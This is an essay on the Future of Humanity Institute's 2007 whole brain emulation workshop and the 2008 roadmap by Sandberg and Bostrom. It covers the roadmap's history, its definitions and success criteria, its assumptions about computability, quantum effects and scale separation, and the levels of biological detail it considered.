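# Whole brain emulation roadmapping at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2007 to 2013

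## The 2007 workshop and the report it produced

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. It would involve recording the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, then building software that reproduces its causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University, gathered about a dozen people for two days to discuss what it would take. In October 2008 two FHI members, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, published a technical report on the question. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), called "the roadmap" below, covers the scanning, image processing, modelling and computing that emulation would need. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, the mathematical modelling of nervous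 systems. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the institute in 2005.

### What there is to copy

The brain does most of its signalling through nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron has a cell body with two kinds of branches. Dendrites bring in signals from other neurons, and an axon carries the neuron's own signal away. An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. At most synapses, the first neuron releases a chemical that makes the second slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is why neuroscientists look for memory there.

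Signals within a neuron are electrical. Ion channels, which are protein pores in the cell's outer membrane, open and close to control the flow of charged atoms such as sodium and potassium. This flow produces a brief pulse of voltage, called a spike, that travels down the axon. A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Some researchers use the word for coarse maps of the links between brain regions, but emulation requires a map of individual neurons and the synapses between them.

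Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the information needed for an emulation has to come from brain tissue. Some people have suggested skipping the scan and instead recording everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, then fitting a model to the recording, but the recording would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, scattered among some 10²² possible connections between pairs of neurons. Unless the wiring has regularities to exploit, specifying which connections exist would take over twenty bits for each existing connection, and specifying their strengths would take more.

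### Proposals before 2007

Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix on the history of the idea begins with the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*, a central computer stores the inhabitants' minds and loads them into newly made bodies. Philosophers including Derek Parfit, John Searle and David Chalmers also wrote about copied or gradually replaced brains, mostly as thought experiments about identity and consciousness.

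Sandberg and Bostrom regard a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle as the first careful analysis of the engineering of brain emulation. Merkle worked out what it would take to process samples of a brain in parallel with electron microscopes and reconstruct the cells by automated image analysis. He predicted that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* surveys progress since the roadmap. At the time of that report, nearly four decades after Merkle's, researchers had connectomes of fruit flies and were still proofreading those of several larval zebrafish.

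The roboticist Hans Moravec brought a technical version of the idea to general readers in *Mind Children* (1988, though Sandberg and Bostrom give the date as 1990). He described replacing a conscious brain with software, neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that anyone would do it that way first, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while splicing itself in. The same equipment could more easily scan a brain by taking it apart.

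In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of what copyable minds would do to an economy. A year later Eugene Leitl sketched a procedure that begins by freezing the brain and dividing it into blocks less than a millimetre wide, so that technicians could thaw and stain each one separately. Leitl listed half a dozen possible scanning methods, from X-ray diffraction to wearing the tissue away under an atomic force microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the sketch covered the freezing in detail but gave little detail on the later steps. Judging by their appendix, nobody before 2007 had worked through every step from preserved tissue to running software with equal care.

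### The meeting of 26 and 27 May 2007

FHI circulated a whitepaper to the participants, who suggested additions before, during and after the meeting. The roadmap combines the whitepaper with these additions. The invited experts came from areas such as computational neuroscience, brain-scanning technology, computing and neurobiology, according to the university's notice of the event (Oxford Martin School, *Workshop*, 2007). Sandberg and Bostrom also list nanotechnology, and they thank thirteen participants by name.

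John Fiala, Kenneth Hayworth, Todd Huffman and Bruce McCormick worked on imaging brain tissue. Randal Koene and Peter Passaro came from computational neuroscience. Leitl also attended, as did Merkle, a pioneer of cryptography who had moved into nanotechnology, and Robert Freitas, who had written at length on nanotechnology's medical uses. The other four were Hanson and the philosophers Nick Shackel, Rebecca Roache and Toby Ord. Ord had moved to philosophy from computer science, as Tom Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. McCormick died later that year, and Sandberg and Bostrom dedicated the roadmap to him.

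The organisers excluded the social and economic effects of emulation from the discussion, along with theories of mind, personal identity and ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such discussions would go better once people understood the brain better, and they expected later workshops to take them up. The exclusion was a slightly odd choice for an institute in a philosophy faculty, and the roadmap's opening pages give the economic impact of copyable brains and the prospect of "digital immortality" as reasons to care about the subject. The choice left two full days for technical matters, including a poll on how much biological detail an emulation would need.

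It is hard to establish how the scientists at the workshop rated their chances of success. In *Scientists as Parrots*, a blog post written straight after the meeting, Robin Hanson (2007) said that most of the dozen attendees were scientists who scan and model brains, and that they were mostly excited and optimistic about eventually emulating whole brains, including human ones. (Going by the fields above, such scientists made up about half of the people whom the roadmap thanks.) When somebody asked whether they would like to produce a consensus statement with more precise expectations about feasibility and rates of progress, they worried about their funding. Their research is expensive, they usually present it to funding agencies in other terms, and they thought the agencies would react badly to the words "whole brain emulation".

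One of the organisers, apparently Bostrom (another comment refers to "Nick's summary"), replied in the comments that he had heard more mixed views. He said the scientists already found it difficult to get money for this kind of work, whatever they called it. Some thought that explaining the larger goal would help them and hoped that FHI might build a community around it, while others feared it would hurt them. He added that the workshop was meant to understand the state of the art and the remaining difficulties well enough to make better projections, not to promote the field.

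There was no consensus statement, and the roadmap's projections rest on the judgement of Sandberg and Bostrom, informed by what the participants told them. Hanson suspected that funders' prejudice kept experts from expressing their optimism, and he wished for prediction markets, in which both sides would have to bet on their beliefs. He may have been right about the funders, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on whole brain emulation are probably more hopeful about it than their colleagues, so their views are weak evidence of what the field thinks.

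### Why FHI took it up

Most of the institute's effort at the time went to other work. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI then had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. He counts the workshop as field-building, which meant persuading other researchers that a neglected topic deserved study and that they could make progress on it. Sandberg's particular interest in emulation, which Ough mentions in his account of how Bostrom came to hire him, surely mattered as well.

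Sandberg and Bostrom argued in print that if people could copy minds like files, the economic consequences could be immense, and that an event of that size was worth investigating even if it was unlikely. They also expected attempts at emulation that fell well short of success to be useful, by pushing neuroscientists towards better models and giving philosophers a concrete test for theories of mind and identity.

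They also thought that emulation was easier to study than its rivals. Because the target already exists, one can list the steps towards it and ask how far along each of them is. For artificial intelligence, they wrote, there was no clear metric of the distance to success. Being able to measure progress towards emulation better does not imply that it would arrive first. Sandberg made this distinction in the abstract of an Oxford seminar, where he called emulation a "very ambitious and remote research goal" but also a well-defined challenge, so that one could analyse its feasibility and perhaps even its timing.

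The remaining worry was that nobody can test a machine that does not exist, and that writing about one easily becomes vague speculation. To address this, Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a standard from *Falsifiable design* (Szabo, 2007), a blog post published a few months before the workshop. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with an interest in law, started from patents. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention fully enough for another engineer to build it, which lawyers call enablement. The law requires a much fuller description in unpredictable fields such as biology and chemistry than in software. No one can meet that requirement for a technology that depends on things not yet invented.

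Szabo proposed relaxing the demand. The designer of a theoretical technology need not explain how to build it, but must describe how it would work if built, identify every assumption that no laboratory has tested, and set out a series of experiments that would reduce the uncertainties step by step. Successful experiments would lead towards a working invention, while failures would show, before anyone had spent much money, that the technology probably could not work as proposed. Szabo thought that a proposal without such a list should have no influence on important decisions.

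Emulation has elements of both the predictable and the unpredictable fields that Szabo distinguishes. Running a very large model on a very large computer is close to the predictable end. How much a slice of dead tissue can reveal about the behaviour of a living synapse is at the unpredictable end, and only experiments will settle it. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted the standard for their own work. They undertook to list the main uncertainties and propose experiments to reduce them, and cited Merkle's 1989 report as a good example of this approach.

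Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft, stressed how speculative much of it was, and argued that when the stakes may be extremely high, people should use the best available methods even if those are weak. Szabo might not have agreed. He expected nearly all futurists to be able to claim a large payoff, and he classed untestable designs as entertaining science fiction, whatever made them untestable. The roadmap is best judged by his stricter rule, by whether people could actually run the experiments it called for.

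### Reception, and attempts at a second edition

The roadmap came out in late October 2008. IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had also founded and chaired, carried a notice dated 29 October, *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008). Early enthusiasm also came from people close to the institute. Hanson called the report a major milestone and emulation the likeliest route to artificial intelligence. A blogger on the philosophy of mind was less enthusiastic. He disliked the institute's transhumanist sympathy for remaking human beings through technology, but he judged the report thorough and serious. He found it curious that the report did not discuss Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate pieces of cortex in detail, and he doubted its assumption that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a brain does.

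At FHI, emulation lived on largely as a subject for talks. The Future of Humanity Institute's own list includes these up to the end of 2013:

| Date | Talk | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2009 | Feasibility, timescales and key challenges | Research seminar, Oxford |
| 3 December 2009 | Whole brain emulation | Cognitive science programme, Pennsylvania |
| 11 April 2010 | Extended minds, neural interfaces and brain emulations | Manchester University |
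| 27 May 2010 | Emulation as the endpoint of neuroinformatics | Google |
| 5 June 2010 | Ethics of emulation | Online workshop on substrate-independent minds |
| 11 February 2011 | Limits and possibilities of computational neuroscience | University of Plymouth |
| 7 June 2011 | Ethics of brain emulation | EPFL, Lausanne |
| 3 October 2011 | Feasibility of emulation | Conference on the philosophy of AI, Thessaloniki |
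| 10 December 2012 | Ethics of emulation | AGI-Impacts conference, Oxford |
| 15 March 2013 | Technology, feasibility and ethics | Gothenburg University |
| 8 April 2013 | Brain emulation | KTH, Stockholm |
| 6 December 2013 | Ethics of large-scale neural simulations | New York University |

The institute's list puts the AGI-Impacts lecture under 2013, which looks like a mistake, since Sandberg dates the conference to December 2012. A good share of the later entries are about ethics, which the workshop had put off. By then the institute was turning to the risks of artificial intelligence, the topic of its conferences in January 2011 and December 2012.

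The words "first draft" seemed to imply a second edition, but it has been slow to appear. The Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to emulation, made the first organised attempt at one with an online workshop on 1 June 2019. On its event page, *Oxford Roadmap Review*, the foundation described the workshop as the start of a critical review, with some of the 2007 participants taking part, and said that it planned the eventual update with FHI. FHI closed in April 2024, and in December 2025 Carboncopies was still describing the update as ongoing.

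The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023 for a workshop chaired by Sandberg and Allison Duettmann. This time the motive was largely AI safety. In the report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers wrote that to their knowledge nobody had comprehensively evaluated the subject since 2008. Sandberg later recalled that many of the original participants had returned. The attendance list includes four of the original thirteen: Hanson, Hayworth, Huffman and Koene. The attendees voted to give small development grants to three projects. The largest grant, $3,000, went towards a workshop to write a survey of methods for imaging neurons and synapses, in effect a new version of one of the roadmap's chapters. Sixty experts attended a second Foresight meeting in Berkeley in May 2024.

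The nearest thing to a successor to the 2008 report is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a full survey of the field produced in October 2025. Max Schons writes on his page about the survey that he and Isaak Freeman set out to write a magazine-style article in November 2024, then expanded it with several co-authors. Sandberg called the 2025 report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he had seen. Schons describes the 2008 report as the field's reference document and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation.

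## What the roadmap means by an emulation, and what it assumes

### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A modern laptop can run a game written for an old console by running a program that does, step by step, what the console's processor and memory would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word in this sense. They define an emulation as reproducing a system's internal chain of causes and including every relevant property, whereas a simulation reproduces the system's outward results, or only some of its properties.

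Which properties are relevant depends on what the copy is for. A programmer writing a console emulator copies the bits in memory and the operations on them and ignores the electronics, but might have to model the circuits too in order to reproduce an analogue video effect. Nobody has a list of the relevant properties of a brain, and several of the roadmap's assumptions are guesses about what would be on it.

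A footnote gives a stricter version. Call the state of the brain at one moment x(t), its inputs I and its output O. One rule, f, takes the brain from each state to the next, and another, g, turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X(t) and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same output to within some tolerance. The formula in the footnote also requires the two states to stay within a fixed distance of each other. The second system is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a system that produces the right outputs only because somebody has built them into G.

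One-to-one relabelling works only between sets of the same size. Software that leaves out individual molecules has far fewer states than a brain, so it cannot match the brain one-to-one. It can at most match a coarser description of the brain, and only if that description follows a rule that does not depend on molecular details. Whether any such description exists is the problem of scale separation, discussed below.

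A smaller difficulty is that the scanning methods Sandberg and Bostrom consider record the structure of dead tissue but not its activity, so the copy cannot begin where the brain left off. They reply that coma patients wake up, and that people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, so a brain can apparently restart from its structure. The copy would probably have amnesia for the period just before the scan.

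Chaos is a more serious problem for the definition. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies no longer resemble each other in detail. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, so it very probably occurs in the brain. Any model with a slightly wrong starting state will then eventually differ from the brain by more than the definition allows, so the definition, taken literally, implies that nothing can simulate a brain.

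Sandberg and Bostrom address this problem by pointing out that people think coherently even though their brains are full of random noise. They tentatively suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original brain might have done. If a woman sometimes has toast for breakfast and sometimes porridge, her emulation may choose toast on a morning when she would have chosen porridge.

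This standard seems right, but it makes emulations harder to check. Even an excellent emulation would diverge from the original brain, so nobody could test it by matching its activity to a recording of the original. A tester would have to compare ranges of behaviour, which is difficult because each brain's life provides only one sample from its range.

### The grades of success

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine achievements, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

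| Criterion | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects in a brain at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
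| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as an ordinary job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
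| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

The first three criteria are milestones on the way to an emulation. The analysis stops at criterion 5 because Sandberg and Bostrom considered the last three poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They also found it unclear whether meeting criteria 4 and 5 would mean meeting the last three as well.

Stopping there is sensible for consciousness and identity. Leaving out 6a is harder to justify, because the economic case for caring about emulation depends on copies that can do jobs, and 6a needs no theory of consciousness. In the most demanding version of 6a, people who know the original talk to the copy and try to tell the difference. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, an interview with one of the workshop's participants, Muehlhauser (2014) defined success as 6a in order to set consciousness and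 identity aside.

### A copy that only behaves correctly

A program trained on recordings of a man might become indistinguishable from him to his friends, even if nothing inside it corresponded to anything in his brain. Under the formal definition, it would be at best a simulation, because its outputs would match his but its rules would not. It would also fail criterion 5, which requires correct internal responses as well as correct behaviour, but it would pass 6a. Meeting a later criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that a system has met the earlier ones.

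In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson defines an emulation differently, as any device with the same input-output behaviour as the source brain. The trained program would therefore qualify if it matched the man in every possible situation. This definition suits an economist, since employers judge workers by what they do.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, agree with Sandberg and Bostrom and use weather forecasting to explain why the internal mechanism matters. A forecast based on statistics from previous days may match one based on a detailed simulation of air currents, but the simulation should do better in conditions that the records do not cover. Recordings of a person's life likewise cover only a small part of what that person might do. A program fitted to them therefore has little basis for predicting what the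 person would do in new situations, while a good copy of the mechanism also works in those situations.

The two definitions are closer in practice, because Hanson's requires correct behaviour in every situation, and it is hard to see how anyone could achieve that for a human without copying much of the mechanism. The difference could still determine whether an emulation meets 6b, if consciousness depends on what happens inside the system.

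The formal definition also allows any one-to-one relabelling, so a program that stored the brain's state in scrambled form, with no part corresponding to any neuron, would count as an emulation. Linssen and Koene are stricter and want the model's architecture to correspond to the brain's. They also treat fidelity as a matter of degree. More detail in each neuron, shorter time steps and more precise numbers all require more computing power, and they propose batteries of tests of both network activity and the person's skills to show which improvements justify the extra computation.

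### The list of assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the assumptions that must hold for whole brain emulation to work. They state which criteria depend on which assumption in only a few cases, so most of the last column in the table below is inference.

| Assumption | Claim | Criteria that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything, including the mind, depends on the physical | None strictly |
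| Multiple realizability | Different physical systems can have the same mental state | 6b, and probably 6c |
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour | 3 and above |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to understand the parts and their interactions, not the whole brain | 3 and above |
| Scale separation | Some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain is sufficient | 3 and above |
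| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately | 3 and above |
| Simulation tractability | A practical computer can run the result | 3 and above |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires the brain and some of the body, not all of it | 4, 5 and 6a |

### Consciousness

Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but unnecessary, because some non-physicalist theories would also let an emulation have a mind. Multiple realizability is more contentious. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. According to the first, a state becomes conscious when the mind has a further thought about it; according to the second, when many mental processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Both define consciousness by what a state does,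 so software could have it. According to the third, the biological theory, consciousness requires the particular machinery of nerve cells.

One argument for the biological theory starts from a 1960 experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then picks any row, they can name three or four letters from it. If the experimenter asks for as many letters as possible from the whole display, they still name only three or four. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters but can report only a few, so being conscious of something cannot just mean having it available for use. Other researchers dispute this reading. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory has not been ruled out, and admits that it is extremely underspecified.

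If the biological theory is true, emulations fail 6b and probably 6c. Mandelbaum thinks they would also fail 6a. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no motives, and without motives it would do no work. Hanson replies that an emulation behaves like the original by definition. Employers, teachers and armies have never known whether the people they deal with have real motives or only act as if they did.

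A commenter who had studied with Mandelbaum objected that Hanson had missed the point. On the commenter's reading, Mandelbaum predicts that a copy of the brain's wiring alone would behave differently from the original. Mandelbaum's paper supports this reading, since it imagines an energetic person whose copy turns out to be a "sickly sloth". If so, the argument is against copying too little, and Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed to copy wiring alone. They expected to need at least the firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses, and thought it very likely that an emulation would have to include chemical messengers nobody had yet discovered.

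Behaviour cannot settle whether an emulation meets 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom write that sufficient apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability, but it probably wouldn't persuade someone who holds the biological theory and already expects a good enough copy to behave normally and feel nothing. Hanson accepts that outsiders would remain unsure. Identity is harder still, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow that even a perfect material copy of a brain might not meet 6c.

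### How much of the body

Brain-centredness faces the weakest opposition. Some philosophers hold that the body, or even objects such as a phone, forms part of the mind. Mandelbaum, who is looking for reasons to doubt emulation, considers this a small obstacle at most, since anyone able to copy a brain could surely give it senses, limbs and things to interact with. Koene told Muehlhauser that it was strange to list brain-centredness as an assumption, because where to draw the boundary is a choice with little bearing on whether emulation is feasible.

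Sandberg and Bostrom plan for the emulation to have a body, either simulated in a virtual world or robotic. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, and an emulation presumably would too. Hormones from the rest of the body also affect mood and aggression, so the software would need to model body chemistry. They estimate that this involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds and note that the levels of most change no faster than about once a second, which is slow compared with brain activity.

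The spinal cord complicates emulation because it learns, and its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. An emulation without the person's own cord would therefore lose some acquired control of the body. A generic cord might adapt, but the emulation could be more or less paralysed for months while it did. Scanning the original cord as well would be easier, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons and weighs 2.5% as much as the brain.

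### Computability

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules and never runs out of memory. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything a physical process can. If the thesis is right and brain activity amounts to computing a function, some program could do what a brain does, though it might not finish in a reasonable time.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has argued that the brain is not computable because the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene told Muehlhauser that Nicolelis had offered no evidence, and that neuroscientists, including Nicolelis, use computer models all the time. The weather is also unpredictable and nonlinear, and forecasters simulate it every day. Koene added that the brain seems to have features that make it more predictable,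 such as many neurons carrying the same signal.

Other doubts concern analogue processes, since voltages and concentrations in the brain vary continuously while a digital computer works in steps. In theory, a machine that could use continuous quantities with unlimited precision might compute things that no Turing machine can. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are made of imperfect, noisy parts and are very unlikely to have such precision, so a digital approximation only has to be finer than the noise.

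The required numerical precision looks modest. If a computer stores a signal in M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or six decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of around a millivolt against background noise of tens of microvolts, which corresponds to roughly seven bits. These recordings add up the activity of many cells, so they are only a rough guide to the precision needed for a single cell. But the default number format on modern computers has 52 bits for the digits alone, and according to Linssen and Koene some neural models already run on eight bits or fewer.

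Koene compares the situation to digital audio, which misses some of the original but captures what listeners care about. A clear example of a human ability that no Turing machine could reproduce would refute the assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that continual failure to build an emulation, if nothing else could explain it, would be some evidence against the assumption.

Randomness is a weaker objection. Some processes in synapses and genes involve so few molecules that the result depends on chance, and noise can be useful because it can push a faint signal over the threshold for detection. A program can add noise with a random number generator or, for true randomness, a physical device. Replacing the brain's noise in this way would fail only if the original noise contained hidden information that influences behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom say there is no evidence for that, or for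 a free will that intervenes from outside physics.

### Quantum effects

A quantum system can be in a combination of several states at once, called a superposition. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and there is a lot of such contact in the warm, wet brain. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have nevertheless proposed that consciousness arises from superpositions in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

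Sandberg and Bostrom rely on calculations that Max Tegmark published in 2000 in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. According to *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026), Tegmark found that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times as long as the microtubule superposition would last.

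Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński disputed Tegmark's figure for microtubules. They changed his assumptions about distances and electrical properties and got coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. When they included orderly layers of water around bundles of microtubules, they got 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is long enough to overlap with neural activity. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a different carrier, the spins of phosphorus nuclei. He estimated that these could stay coherent for about a second in solution and about 10⁵ seconds, more than a day, inside one kind of molecule.

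*Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) drops Tegmark's assumption that the surroundings keep no trace of earlier interactions. This changes almost nothing for neurons. If the surroundings of microtubules have a much longer memory than ordinary water, his estimate of their decoherence time may no longer be an upper limit, but this does not show that anything in the cell uses the extra time.

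Sandberg and Bostrom also place Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber among those who think the brain could protect superpositions. This is only partly right, because Rosa and Faber conclude in *Quantum Models of Mind* that decoherence rules out the Penrose-Hameroff model, though they leave room for other quantum theories of the brain. Henry Stapp accepts in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* that decoherence happens but claims that mental effort acts on the brain regardless, so the argument from decoherence does not apply to his theory.

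The decoherence times alone are therefore less conclusive than Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008. Their better argument, which still seems to hold, is that nobody has found a brain function that ordinary physics and chemistry cannot explain. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) reports that Donadi and colleagues have experimentally refuted one prediction connected with the microtubule theory.

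Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has 10¹⁶ microtubules. If the quantum theories were right and each microtubule held one quantum bit, no ordinary computer could ever simulate the system. If the quantum effects stayed inside individual cells, emulation would require 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each, and no proposed scanning method could record the necessary information.

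### Understanding the parts without the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "non-organicism" for the claim that a brain can be emulated without being fully understood. This claim makes emulation look easier than explaining the mind. A builder would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, but would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how it contributes to intelligence. For example, if rhythmic firing across the brain helps to combine sights and sounds into one experience, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm without anyone having programmed it. Builders would still need some wider understanding to decide which data to collect and to recognise when the result is wrong.

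A rule for a neuron has to cover only how it responds to the signals and chemicals that reach it, wherever they came from. The parts of a brain have so many connections that what each one does depends on what all the others are doing, but this doesn't mean that someone must understand the whole brain before writing rules for its parts.

Mandelbaum makes a related point about neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off. If the properties that matter lie below the level of neurons, he argues, emulation loses the advantage that non-organicism was supposed to give it. He seems to confuse needing more detail with needing more understanding. More detail requires more data and computing, but it doesn't necessarily require understanding the whole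 brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation at finer levels requires less understanding, because scientists know basic mechanics far better than they know what brain regions compute.

The assumption of component tractability is more open to doubt. In their summary table, Sandberg and Bostrom rate undiscovered neuromodulators as a minor problem, on the grounds that they will resemble the known ones. Elsewhere they call quantitative models of neuromodulator interactions a sizeable challenge, which seems more accurate.

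Koene told Muehlhauser that the document was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. He said it lacked system identification, in which researchers treat a piece of brain as a closed box, record the signals going in and coming out, and work out the function that connects them. His model for this was Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Koene also said that pretty much everyone involved agreed with him, but his statement is the only evidence of this, and he was revising a plan of his own at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom do list, as a milestone, a demonstration that scans can reveal how the parts function, but they give no method for recording the living brain if that demonstration fails.

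### Scale separation

A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour follows rules that leave out the small-scale details. NECSI's *Separation of scales* gives the example of the Earth's orbit, which an astronomer can work out by treating the planet as a point and ignoring everything happening on it.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser as their example. Inside it, huge numbers of atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field. These interactions produce a few patterns of light, called modes, which grow or die away much more slowly. One can predict the laser's behavior using equations for the modes alone. Similarly, a programmer can work with ones and zeros without considering the currents in the computer.

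Turbulent fluid, by contrast, contains swirls of every size, each affecting the others, with no gap between large and small scales where a modeller could safely stop. Engineers can get usable average flows from approximate models of turbulence, so Sandberg and Bostrom slightly overstate the difficulty when they say that large-scale prediction is impossible without simulating all the small-scale motion. But an emulation would need much more than averages, because it has to preserve what makes one brain different from another.

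The best reason to doubt that brains resemble lasers is that small causes can have large effects in a brain. Researchers have changed an animal's response in a sensory task by stimulating a single neuron. A model therefore cannot average neurons together, but it might still be able to simplify what happens inside each one. If a simplified synapse passes on the same signals and changes strength in the same way as a real one, the remaining chemical detail affects the rest of the brain only as noise, which the softer definition of emulation allows.

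To test whether scale separation exists, Sandberg and Bostrom propose modelling small neural systems at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the real tissue. If a model reproduces the functions that matter, scale separation exists for that system at or above the model's level. A failure is harder to interpret, because the data may be at fault or the model may need to go one level deeper, and in principle this could continue down to atoms. This is a weakness by Szabo's standard of falsifiable design, since experiments can confirm the assumption fairly cleanly but can refute it only by showing that a model would need more detail than any practical computer could handle.

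Whether a simulation is tractable therefore depends on where the separation lies. Koene argued to Muehlhauser that since biological brains run the mind fairly efficiently, engineers should be able to build machines that do the same. This argument is more encouraging for special-purpose hardware built around the brain's functions, once somebody has identified them, than for a general-purpose computer that has to calculate, molecule by molecule, the processes that occur naturally in brain tissue.

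## How much biological detail an emulation needs

If brains have scale separation, a builder still has to find the scale at which it occurs, because that determines what the model of each neuron must include. At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala introduced eleven levels of detail for an emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for the roadmap. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

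| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations of information and rules for processing it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each region as a single module, with the links typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds each neuron's firing properties and the changing states of synapses |
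| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and the state of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of cell chemistry |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those structures sit, and the internal geometry of the cell |
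| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most of the argument is about levels 4 to 6. A typical neuron at level 4 adds up its incoming signals, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. A level 5 model usually includes the neuron's shape as well. It divides the neuron's branches into small compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates the currents between them. At level 6 the compartments also contain chemicals whose concentrations change. A single emulation could mix levels, with more detail in whichever parts of the brain turn out to need it.

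A finer model requires more data and computing but less understanding of what each part computes. A model at level 10 would need the type and position of every molecule in the brain, and a computer that can update them all in very short time steps. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that leaves out their inner workings might use steps of that length. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that following individual channels and enzymes would require steps ten to a thousand times shorter.

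They also thought the first emulations might need more biological detail than later ones. Early builders would not know what they could safely leave out, so they would keep anything that might matter and simplify once they had a working system to experiment on.

### The workshop poll

The roadmap's choice of level came from an informal poll of the participants. Most seemed to think that an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suspected that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but thought a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics.

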